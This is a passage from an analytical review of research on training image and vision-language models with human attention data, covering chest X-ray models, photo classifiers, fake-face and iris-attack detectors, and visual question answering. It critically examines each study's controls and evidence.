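*Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CoGaze, a model pretrained on 240,422 X-rays and their reports from a Boston hospital. Only 1,711 cases had gaze data, which came from the Karargyris and REFLACX recordings. The radiologists in those recordings dictated as they read the X-rays, so each sentence has its own gaze heatmap.

For each sentence, the network computes how similar its internal representation of the sentence is to that of every image patch, then rescales the similarities to sum to one. The gaze loss compares this distribution, S, with the gaze heatmap, G:

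JS(G‖S) = ½ KL(G‖M) + ½ KL(S‖M), with M = (G + S)/2

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the plain KL divergence used in the robot studies, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which limits how much a bad recording can harm training. CoGaze needs no gaze data after pretraining.

Adding the gaze loss made the model's reports on new images from the same hospital slightly more accurate. The F1 score, which counts both missed and falsely reported findings, rose from 0.507 to 0.522. But a version trained with gaze data for only 18 images scored 0.489, lower than the version with none. That version probably also had an extra loss for classifying diseases, so gaze may not explain the whole difference. Still, the drop suggests that scores may vary between training runs by about as much as gaze seemed to help.

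CoGaze also did well on tuberculosis X-rays from Shenzhen, China, a collection it wasn't trained on. It had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.715 for the next best model. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without gaze on these X-rays. CoGaze also differs from the other models in its image encoder and its use of patients' histories, so its lead may have little to do with gaze.

Some of the other comparisons are misleading. When trained on all the labels in a pneumothorax dataset, CoGaze reached an F1 of 97.4%, while six older methods scored 72% to 76%, but those six scores came from an earlier benchmark. The three rival methods that Liu's group ran itself scored 96% to 97%, and one of them, which does not use gaze, tied with CoGaze.

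### A model that writes out where to look

GazeX, the 2-billion-parameter model from *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, learned to predict gaze. It was trained on 2,442 REFLACX recordings. For each finding a radiologist mentioned, the researchers clustered the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds and recorded each cluster's center and a box around its brightest part. They also made short videos showing the clusters on the X-ray in the order the radiologist looked at them.

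The model was then trained to predict the clusters for a given finding, imitate the viewing sequence, and put shuffled video frames back in order.

Given the text of a finding, GazeX predicted cluster centers that correlated with the radiologists' at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL, the general model it was built on, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically after training on the boxes but not the sequences.

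However, the wording of a finding reveals much about its location. "Left basilar opacity" means a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, so a program could guess the location without the image. Comparing GazeX with the average gaze location for each type of finding would show how much information GazeX gets from the X-ray itself.

Learning to predict gaze seems to have helped with diagnosis. Removing any of the three tasks lowered accuracy on reports from the Boston hospital where the training images came from, and removing either of the two sequence tasks lowered it the most. GazeX also had the highest F1 of the models compared on X-rays from Indiana University, which it had not trained on. But the researchers tested the versions with tasks removed only on the Boston data, so it is unclear how much gaze helped on the Indiana X-rays.

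### Cursor traces from 501 radiologists

Both systems rely on recordings from at most six radiologists, because eye tracking requires special equipment. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *CheXthought* by collecting data through a website. They recruited 501 radiologists in 71 countries, more than half of them trainees or fellows. The radiologists explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were attending to, producing 103,592 reasoning traces and 6.6 million attention points on 50,312 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert Plus collection.

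The points come from cursor tracing, not eye tracking, so they are a saliency annotation. The radiologists chose every point deliberately and linked it to what they were saying, so the data contain fewer stray glances than eye-tracking data would. But a cursor misses quick looks and anything the radiologist noticed without pointing to it. The website also made the original report available after about two minutes, while a typical reading took more than five, so the report may have influenced where radiologists placed some of the points.

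Sharma and colleagues used these data to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general vision-language model. They trained several versions on the same images, changing only the accompanying text. One version learned from the radiologists' reasoning and attention points, and another from the reasoning alone. The others learned from ordinary reports or from reasoning written by GPT 5.2.

All the versions were tested on X-rays from two outside sources, the NIH and MIMIC (the Boston collection). Each test used 150 healthy images and 150 with disease. The table gives accuracy in percent.

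| Training text | NIH, healthy | NIH, disease | MIMIC, healthy | MIMIC, disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.7 | 7.3 | 58.0 | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT 5.2's reasoning | 42.0 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 25.0 |
| Reports | 64.7 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Radiologists' reasoning | 76.0 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning and attention points | 73.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 62.7 |

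Attention points raised overall accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, or 62 more correct answers out of 600. Fifty of these were on healthy MIMIC images, most of which the reasoning-only model had wrongly called abnormal. The main benefit was therefore fewer false alarms on images from one hospital. On NIH images, accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points. Results also varied widely by disease. On MIMIC, the detection rate rose from 56% to 88% for fluid around the lungs but fell from 40% to 4% for pneumonia.

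The gain is too large to be chance variation between test images, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs, since Sharma and colleagues don't report repeating the training. They also didn't measure accuracy on new images from Stanford, so we can't calculate how much of the gain is specific to the distribution shift.

### Hiding the evidence

Sharma and colleagues ran several tests of visual faithfulness, meaning whether a model's findings depend on what the image shows. In one, they blacked out the region containing the disease and counted how often each model still reported the disease. The model trained with attention points did so in 4% of cases, the reasoning-only model in 6%, and the original model in 19.6%. The reduction seems to come almost entirely from the radiologists' reasoning. The difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance.

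A low rate can also mean that the model rarely reports the disease even when it is visible. The model trained with attention points never reported pneumonia after the region was blacked out, but it also missed most of the visible pneumonia in the NIH and MIMIC tests.

In another test, which used low-resolution images, the model trained with attention points recognized the poor quality in 90% of cases, compared with 30% for the reasoning-only model and 62% for the original model. This test measures whether a model notices poor image quality, not whether it uses the right region. When given no image at all, every model tested still reported disease every time.

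### Saliency maps that didn't become more human

Sharma and colleagues made Grad-CAM saliency maps for both models on 300 X-rays that neither was trained on, and compared them with the radiologists' attention maps. This was the most direct test of whether attention training changed which parts of an image the model relies on.

Agreement with the human maps improved for some diseases, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). It fell for lung opacity, pneumothorax, pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and edema. Averaged over ten diseases, the "residual" correlation with the human maps fell from 0.083 without attention training to −0.004 with it. The paper doesn't define "residual", but it presumably means that the researchers first removed the pattern common to all the images.

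Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention data changed the model's behavior without making its visual search human-like. They also say the model's maps moved further from the human ones in most cases, but this makes the change sound larger than it was. A correlation of 0.083 explains less than 1% of the variation, so the maps barely matched the human ones to begin with. The paper doesn't report residual agreement between radiologists, which would show how high the correlation could reasonably go.

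### Writing coordinates and constraining attention

The model became more accurate although its Grad-CAM maps moved no closer to the radiologists'. Both results can hold because learning to write coordinates doesn't require a model to use the places they refer to. The paper doesn't spell out its loss, but fine-tuning a language model normally means minimizing

L = −Σₜ ln p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

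where wₜ is the next piece of text, which may be a word or part of a coordinate. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. How the model arrived at that probability makes no difference.

Suppose the text reads "blunting of the right costophrenic angle". This angle, the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, is in roughly the same place on every standard chest X-ray. A model can learn its usual coordinates and write them correctly without examining that part of the image.

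*Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (2025) instead constrains the model's internal processing. It uses an attention-alignment loss like the one in the robot studies, with an expert AI model's attention as the target. The penalty applies even if every word the model writes is correct. CoGaze's loss also acts on internal features, but only during pretraining, so later training for a specific task can undo its effect. An internal constraint doesn't guarantee better diagnoses either, since *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that a model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

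This also explains why GazeX's correlation of 0.63 doesn't conflict with CheXthought's correlation near zero. GazeX's is based on the locations the model outputs, while CheXthought's is based on an estimate of what influenced the model. Measuring both in the same model would show how much they can differ.

Writing coordinates could still improve diagnosis in other ways. Each word a language model writes depends on the text before it, so naming one location after another might lead it to check each region before reaching a conclusion. Radiologists rated explanations from the model trained with attention points higher for describing locations correctly (4.33 against 4.00 out of 5 on NIH images, and 4.26 against 3.84 on MIMIC), but slightly lower on both datasets for supporting their conclusions.

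The points might also help simply by adding more text to learn from. Researchers could test this by training another version on points shuffled between patients.

### Whether Grad-CAM can be trusted here

One could reply that the model did learn to use the right regions and that Grad-CAM failed to show it. Grad-CAM resembles the class activation map from the knee study, but it replaces the final-layer weights with average gradients:

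map(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · fₖ(x, y)), where αₖ is the average of ∂s/∂fₖ over all positions

Here fₖ is the activity of feature k and s is the score being explained. In a classifier, s is the score for a disease. A language model writes hundreds of words, each with its own score, so the researcher has to choose which words to explain, as well as which layer to use. Sharma and colleagues don't specify either choice. As with the class activation map, activity at one position may also depend on other parts of the image.

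A single map may also not show what a small part of the model is doing. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a few attention heads, the parallel units within a transformer layer, could locate objects without being trained to. Attention points might have changed a few such heads without much effect on the Grad-CAM map.

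These are good reasons to doubt that attention training made the model less human-like, but they are not evidence that it made the model more human-like. The blackout test, which doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, also showed no clear difference between the models with and without attention training, although both rates were so low that they could not have differed much. The objection to Grad-CAM maps also applies when they look favorable. Liu and colleagues present them as evidence that CoGaze focuses on disease, and several papers on earlier gaze-trained classifiers relied on similar pictures.

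A better test would blur parts of the image, as ActGaze does, and compare the effect of blurring regions that radiologists marked with the effect of blurring unmarked regions of the same size. *Where To Look?* (2026) proposes a finer version, which measures how much each image token causally affects the output and correlates this with how much the token overlaps the relevant region.

### Attention points as hints

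Sharma and colleagues also tried giving attention points to models that had never trained on them. They added a viewing path to the prompt as text, without changing the image or the model. The paths came in three types, based on how radiologists had moved the cursor. Broad paths covered an average of 11.7 of 16 chest zones, central paths 10.0, and narrow paths 6.4. As a control, they used points scattered at random over the image.

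They tested the original Qwen3-VL model and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, on 150 healthy images and 150 with disease. The table covers the images that each model initially got completely wrong and shows the percentage it corrected with each type of hint.

| Hint | Missed disease, Qwen3-VL | Missed disease, MedGemma | False alarms, Qwen3-VL | False alarms, MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
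| Narrow path | 70 | 76 | 83 | 93 |
| Central path | 68 | 78 | 56 | 75 |
| Broad path | 67 | 54 | 44 | 58 |
| Random points | 12 | 41 | 21 | 14 |

The random points are a useful control because a model that answers the same question twice will correct some mistakes by luck. The radiologists' paths did much better than the random points.

Hints also caused new errors. On healthy images the models had already judged correctly, narrow paths added 0.3 to 0.5 false findings per image. On diseased images where MedGemma had already found something, every type of path added more false findings than correct ones. Since nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, a hospital would have to give hints for every image. When the reported changes are averaged, weighted by the number of images in each group, narrow paths reduced false findings by about 0.8 per image for Qwen3-VL and 0.5 for MedGemma.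 Random points reduced them by about 0.1 for Qwen3-VL and increased them by about 0.1 for MedGemma.

The interpretation depends on whether each hint came from a radiologist who had read that particular X-ray, which the paper doesn't specify. If so, the cursor's path could reveal the radiologist's diagnosis, as gaze can when a classifier receives it at test time. For example, a cursor that never lingers suggests a healthy chest.

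If the same general path were used for every image, it couldn't contain information about a particular patient. The improvement would then have to come from directing the model to useful parts of the chest or from a more orderly prompt.

Two results make the first possibility plausible. Narrow paths corrected both missed disease and false alarms, so they didn't just make the models more or less willing to report disease. They were also the best hints overall, even though radiologists who searched narrowly agreed with the original reports less often (68.3%) than those who searched broadly (78.2%). If the hints worked by teaching a good search strategy, broad paths should have helped more. Giving each model a real path from another patient with a different diagnosis would help settle the question.

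## Photo classifiers trained on regions that people marked

Marking a chest X-ray takes medical training, but anyone with a web browser can mark the important parts of an everyday photo. Researchers have therefore collected marks for far more photos than they could have studied with eye trackers. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories that has long been the standard test of image recognition.

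Photo classifiers take shortcuts too. If people mostly photograph dogs on lawns, a network can learn to recognize grass instead of dogs.

### A game for marking photos

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected marks through an online game called ClickMe. Players saw a photo with its category and painted over the parts most useful for recognizing it. A neural network classified the object from the painted parts alone, and players earned more points the sooner it was correct. Each round ended after seven seconds. During 2017, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photos. They mostly painted the face when the photo showed an animal.

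Players don't seem to have learned to paint whatever helped the network, even if it wouldn't help a person. The 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their games than in the first, succeeding in 53.6% of rounds in both.

The group also tested whether the marked parts help other people. Participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photo showed an animal. When the visible parts were those that ClickMe players had marked most, accuracy peaked with only 6% of the pixels showing. It didn't peak until the whole photo was visible when the parts were chosen using maps from Salicon, a dataset of people's mouse movements as they viewed photos without a task. The ClickMe parts are therefore enough for recognition, though people may normally use other parts too.

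Linsley and colleagues then trained a network that multiplies its features by a learned attention mask, penalizing masks that differed from the ClickMe maps. As a control, they replaced each map with a box drawn around the same marks. The table shows the percentage of photos the network misclassified.

| Target for the mask | Trained on marked photos only | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
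| None | 53.9 | 27.3 |
| Boxes around the marks | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| ClickMe maps | 49.3 | 26.2 |

The maps helped but the boxes didn't, so the detail within the marks seems to matter. However, the group reports tuning the penalty's weight only for the maps. The maps also helped much less on the full collection, where only about 15% of the photos had them.

All these errors are on ImageNet photos, so they don't show whether the network relied less on backgrounds. On photos from COCO, another collection, the mask of the ClickMe-trained network overlapped much better with the outlines of animals and vehicles (0.26 against 0.03, where 1 is perfect). But Linsley and colleagues didn't measure how well the network recognized those objects.

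### Aligning a network's sensitivity with the marks

Four years later, several of the same researchers used the ClickMe maps in a method that works without an attention mask. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) first compared 84 existing networks with people. As networks became more accurate, their agreement with the human maps fell. Half of the networks matched the human maps no better than the average of all the ClickMe maps did.

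Their "neural harmonizer" compares the human map h with the gradient g, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

L = L_class + λ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺ ‖

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and the full version also includes a standard penalty on large weights. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several scales. Gradients are usually speckled, so a gradient map may match the marks poorly pixel by pixel even if it highlights the right part of the object. The coarser scales reward this approximate match.

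The function z rescales each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. A map with the values 5, 1, 1 and 1 becomes 1.73, 0, 0 and 0, and so does a map with values one tenth as large. The network therefore can't lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, whereas in AutoFocus-IL it could lower the penalty by shrinking its activity. But the penalty doesn't apply to regions where the network's sensitivity is below average, so weak reliance on the background can remain.

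Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Some of this accuracy gain may come from the training recipe rather than the human maps. Fel and colleagues confirmed for two other networks that their recipe without human maps matched published accuracy, but they mention no such check for the transformer. Harmonizing another network, EfficientNetB0, raised agreement sharply but barely changed accuracy.

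The main paper reports no test with new backgrounds, lighting or photo collections. In the nearest equivalent, networks and people judged whether a photo showed an animal when they could see only some of the parts people had marked. The harmonized transformer needed about as much of the marked area as people did, and less than the ordinary transformer. This is evidence that it used the marked parts, since the rest of the photo was hidden. But the test doesn't show whether a visible, misleading background would still fool it.

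*Adversarial alignment* (2023) later tested harmonized networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. According to its title, harmonization broke a trade-off between how strong an attack must be and how relevant its changes are to human perception. This robustness is useful, but a network that withstands such changes can still rely on background features such as grass.

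### Detecting faces from unfamiliar generators

The clearest test of marks under changed conditions comes from a detector of computer-generated faces. Such a detector can learn the quirks of the generators in its training data and then fail on a new one. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to choose which was which and highlight the regions that supported their choice. The researchers kept only the marks from correct answers, which left 1,821 images for training.

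The loss gives equal weight to classification and to agreement with the marks:

L = ½ ‖s_human − s_model‖² − ½ ln p(correct class)

Here s_human is the average of the marks and s_model is a class activation map, as in the knee X-ray study. Boyd and colleagues trained four standard networks ten times each, with and without the marks. They also trained them without marks on seven times as many images. The table gives their reported AUC for each generator, averaged over the four networks.

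| Generator | No marks | With marks | No marks, 7× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (also in training) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ProGAN | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The paper describes all six generators as absent from training, but about half of the synthetic faces that participants marked came from StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 can therefore serve as the familiar generator in a rough estimate of the shift-specific gain. Marks raised the AUC by 0.13 on StyleGAN2 and by an average of 0.09 on the other five, so the shift-specific gain was −0.04. Marks clearly helped on most of the new generators, but no more than on StyleGAN2. The comparison is imperfect because the real faces in the StyleGAN2 test may have come from a different collection than those in training.

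The comparison with more data is less convincing than it looks. Training on seven times the data beat training with the marks in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and generator, all involving StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN2-ADA. In other cases, the added images made a network worse. One network's AUC on StyleGAN2 fell from 0.83 to 0.71, although its training data included StyleGAN2 images. Boyd and colleagues blame overfitting. Another possible reason is that people had correctly judged all the original images, so those fakes may have had more visible flaws than the added ones.

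In one control, automatic outlines of facial features replaced the marks. The outlines helped, but less than the marks did. So part of the benefit came from directing the networks to the face, and people's choice of regions added more.

The generators used in *CYBORG* are now outdated, but its approach has had several successors. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (2023) tested losses that concentrate a network's activation map without using human marks to decide where. This also improved detection, so some of the benefit of the marks may come from making the map more compact. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) extended the comparison between human maps and added training data. Networks trained without the maps needed 2.4 times as much data to match those trained with them at detecting fake irises,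 and 6.1 times as much for chest X-rays. For synthetic faces, they still fell short even with more data.

### Marks and gaze in the same loss

Iris scanners face a similar problem, because people may try to fool them with printed photos, glass eyes or patterned contact lenses, and new tricks keep appearing. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) compared marks with gaze for detecting such attacks in *VISER*. For each of seven types of attack or abnormal eye, they trained a network 12 times on the other six types, using a *CYBORG*-style loss, and tested it on the type left out.

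The researchers set each network to reject 1% of genuine eyes. At that setting, the network trained without human maps missed 77.8% of the unfamiliar attacks. Training with hand marks raised the miss rate by 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on how blurred the marks were, and automatic outlines of the iris raised it by 1 point. All four versions of recorded gaze lowered it, by 8 to 11 points.

The effect varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. The best version of gaze cut the share of printouts missed from 55% to 19% and the share of artificial eyes missed from 99% to 63%. For printouts of eyes with patterned lenses, the share missed rose from 23% to 39%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. The comparison covers only seven types of attack, so the advantage might not hold for another type.

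The experiment also doesn't isolate the difference between marking and looking. The marks came from an earlier study with different participants, who had to highlight five regions per image. Dowling and colleagues suggest that some people added unimportant regions to reach five, while others needed more than five. The gaze maps came from experts and non-experts who had no such quota.

*Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) had used the same marks to alter the training images instead of adding a loss, and accuracy improved on every type of attack left out of training. The marks therefore contained useful information, even though training with the *VISER* loss didn't benefit from it.

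### What people believe, where they look and what they use

People mark the regions they believe matter, but they can be wrong, or unable to point to what they noticed, such as an overall impression that a face is too smooth. Marking can also change how they do the task. In Boyd's study, participants identified the synthetic face 69% of the time, while people in an earlier version without marking did no better than chance. The marks may therefore show how people judge faces when they have to justify their answers, which is perhaps more useful for training a detector than how they usually judge them.

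Recording gaze doesn't require people to explain anything, but it also captures looks that served no purpose. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) points out that people tend to look at certain parts of any picture regardless of the task, and that they can recognize a scene in an instant without moving their eyes. Someone might recognize a kitchen from its layout, then look at a bowl of fruit, and later mark the stove as the reason. Neither the gaze nor the mark would then show that they had used the layout.

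Linsley's experiment showed that the marked parts were enough for recognition. Hiding only those parts would test whether people need them. Running both tests on marks and gaze from the same people would give a fairer comparison of the two than *VISER*'s.

### Gaze as an input for everyday photos

Researchers have since used eye tracking on photo collections large enough to train a classifier. In *Gaze-Guided Learning*, Li, Xue and Su (2025) recorded the gaze of 20 people viewing all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They used software to enlarge each picture from 32 to 1,024 pixels across, then showed it for five seconds.

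The motivating example is a classifier that confuses buses and horses because it associates both with people. The network turns the sequence of gaze points into features and combines them with image features. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.2% with a vision transformer and from 71.0% to 81.8% with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

These gains don't show that the network avoids shortcuts. It receives human gaze with every test image, and that gaze may reveal part of the answer, as a doctor's gaze can. Researchers could measure how much by training a classifier on gaze alone. The evidence about shortcuts is limited to attention maps for selected mistakes, and Li and colleagues report no test with shuffled gaze or with bus photos with the people removed. The baselines are also weak, since pretrained networks normally exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when fully fine-tuned.

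Other recent studies have focused on making networks direct their attention more as people do. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) used a gaze penalty to train vision-language models on first-person video. The share of a model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%, and the models did better at their tasks. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) introduced a classifier that views an image through a few small glimpses. The component that contributed most to its accuracy made its sequence of glimpses less human-like, and the researchers had to add other mechanisms to restore the resemblance.

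### More human attention, unchanged accuracy

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to match the Salicon maps. He also trained a second copy with each photo paired with another photo's map, a control that most of these studies lack. The correctly paired maps brought the model's attention closer to people's than the shuffled ones did, so the model had learned something about individual photos. The effect on what it attended to was small, however. People's preference for living things over objects measured 0.077 on his scale, compared with 0.021 for the original model, 0.025 for the copy trained on shuffled maps and 0.029 for the copy trained on the correct ones, so half of the increase didn't require the right maps.

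Training barely changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, on versions with added noise, blur or fog, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Human-like attention therefore did not measurably improve robustness in these tests.

The method left little room for the model's answers to change. Its loss also penalized changes to the summary of the image that the model uses to choose a category, and the final classification layer stayed frozen. If that penalty had reached zero, the model would have given exactly the same answers as before. The experiment shows that a model's attention can become somewhat more human without changing what the model recognizes, but it didn't test whether a model that was free to change its answers would become more robust. The choice of maps may also have limited the benefit, since Salicon's maps were much less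 useful for recognition than ClickMe's in the ClickMe experiment.

The same procedure failed on ResNet-50, reducing both accuracy, from 80.3% to 68.7%, and agreement with people. Knights suggests it failed because convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism to adjust. But the neural harmonizer had raised both accuracy and agreement in the same type of network, so the problem may be this loss or its settings.

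Marked regions seem best suited to helping classifiers cope with new backgrounds. An older study, *CASTing Your Model* (Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues, 2020), tested this case with regions outlined by software. It trained networks without category labels, by having them match different crops of the same photo. Such a network can match two crops of a dog by the grass around it, so the study penalized the network when its Grad-CAM map missed the main objects. The resulting networks coped substantially better when the objects appeared on different backgrounds. Repeating the test with ClickMe maps in place of the software's outlines would show whether people's choice of parts adds any protection beyond separating the object from its background.

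## Matching a human attention map without using the right features

Researchers have tested wrong maps, like Knights's shuffled ones, more thoroughly in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a photo. In the best-known test, the wrong maps raised accuracy as much as the human ones.

### Answering without looking

A model that answers questions about photos can often guess the answer from the question alone. About 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model that always gives that answer does fairly well on them without using the photo. The VQA-CPv2 test exposes this guessing by rearranging a standard set of questions so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the most common sport might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

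Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to break the habit with saliency annotations. People had looked at blurred photos and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question, which produced maps for about 6% of the data. The network in this study detects objects and answers from a list of image regions. Each region k gets a human score:

s_k = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

Here E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region. The region's network score measures how much the correct answer's score would change if the region's features changed slightly. For every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, the HINT loss adds the difference between their network scores. Suppose the question is what color the bananas are, and people found the bananas more relevant than the fruit stand. If the network scores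 are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stand, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

The group also applied the same loss to model attention, which left accuracy on VQA-CPv2 at 39.4%, compared with 39.5% for the original network and 46.7% when the loss was applied to the gradient-based score. Their explanation is that later layers can ignore what an attended region contains. When they hid one region at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with model attention and 0.48 with the gradient-based score.

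*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduced SCR, a method that also corrects wrong answers. Asked what a man is eating, a network may answer "hot dog" because that answer was common in training, even if it has found the banana in his hand. SCR makes the correct answer more sensitive to the most influential relevant region and competing wrong answers less sensitive to it.

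SCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.2% with human maps, and to 49.5% with regions taken from people's written explanations. A version that used neither achieved about nine tenths of the gain, reaching 48.5%. It chose regions by matching detected objects to nouns in the question and answer.

### Inverted and random maps

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) retrained both methods on deliberately wrong maps. Inverted maps gave the highest scores to the regions people had found least relevant. Random maps gave each region an arbitrary score, which either stayed fixed or changed with every pass through the data. The table gives percent accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five training runs. The human information was attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR.

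| Target | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

All the wrong maps came within 0.2 percentage points of the human ones, while the gains over the original network were 8 to 9 points. None of the differences between maps was statistically significant.

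Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the methods worked by disrupting what the network had learned, including its guessing habits. Those habits help when the common answers stay the same between training and testing. On VQAv2, the original collection, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, the group replaced the maps with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer toward zero, whether it is right or wrong. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer now contributes

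−ln p − ln(1 − p)

The first term is the usual loss and the second is the new penalty. Their sum is 2.41 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.5, so the network can lower its loss by making less confident predictions. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions, without using any maps, raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The human maps did have some effect on which regions the network used. The researchers counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant. By this measure, 29.76% of correct answers were properly grounded with HINT and 19.78% with SCR, higher shares than with the wrong maps. But better grounding did not improve accuracy, and most correct answers still depended mainly on a region outside those three.

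These results also show why even a large shift-specific gain isn't enough to show that human attention helped. If VQAv2 serves as the familiar condition, HINT's shift-specific gain is about 11 points with human maps and about 13 with random maps.

### A change in answers, not in images

VQA-CPv2 changes how often each answer is correct, but it adds nothing misleading to the photos. The confounder is in the wording of the question, which a map of the photo can't mark. So the failure of human maps here doesn't show that they would also fail when the confounder is an object in the photo, such as a chest drain or a dashboard light.

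Anything that weakens the old guessing habits also raises scores on the test. Most of HINT's original gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. The original network did worse than chance on these questions because it had learned the wrong habit for the test. On questions that weren't about numbers or yes/no, accuracy rose only from 43.0% to 45.9%.

A network can even benefit from favoring answers that were rare in training. If 80% of the answers to some type of question are "no" in training and 80% are "yes" in the test, a network that always answers "yes" would score 80% on those questions without using the photos. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, call this inverse language bias. They repeated the inverted-map control with HINT and concluded that HINT's gains don't necessarily come from looking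 at relevant regions.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) makes the broader criticism that researchers designed almost all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP specifically to do well on its test set. The paper treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

A generic disruption can't explain GazeAct's robot results, since uniform and central targets lowered the success rate there.

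### Replies with better losses and cleaner inputs

The main reply to Shrestha's study came from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*. They combined an alignment loss with three other objectives:

- The network should answer correctly when it sees only the relevant regions.
- It should be uncertain when it sees only the irrelevant ones.
- Its answer should not be sensitive to irrelevant regions.

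These objectives constrain the answer itself, so a network can't satisfy them all just by producing a human-like map. The group tested the method on three collections, each with a test set in which the common answers had changed. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same network design that Shrestha and colleagues used. The last column compares VisFIS with training without maps, using unrounded results.

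| Collection | No maps, familiar | No maps, changed | VisFIS, familiar | VisFIS, changed | Random maps, changed | Shift-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 71.4 | 36.8 | 72.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 | 5.5 |
| GQA | 51.8 | 31.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 | 0.1 |
| VQA-HAT | 37.5 | 28.8 | 38.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 | 1.2 |

This time the content of the maps mattered, since random maps lowered accuracy on all three collections. The benefit specific to changed conditions appeared mainly on CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes whose maps exactly outline the relevant objects. The maps for GQA come from annotations of the objects in each scene. Only VQA-HAT uses maps of what people chose to look at, and the benefit specific to changed conditions was small there. A stronger network gained much less on CLEVR-XAI, improving from 73.8% to 74.8% on the changed test.

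HINT and SCR themselves did poorly in this comparison. On VQA-HAT's changed test, which left out the yes/no and number questions, HINT scored 27.4% and SCR 28.3%, both slightly below the network trained without maps.

The most accurate network didn't have the most human-like saliency maps. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the network's maps and the reference maps was 0.29 without supervision. The alignment loss alone raised the correlation to 0.37 and raised accuracy on the changed test to 41.6%. With all the objectives, accuracy rose further, to 43.8%, but the correlation fell to 0.23, lower than without supervision.

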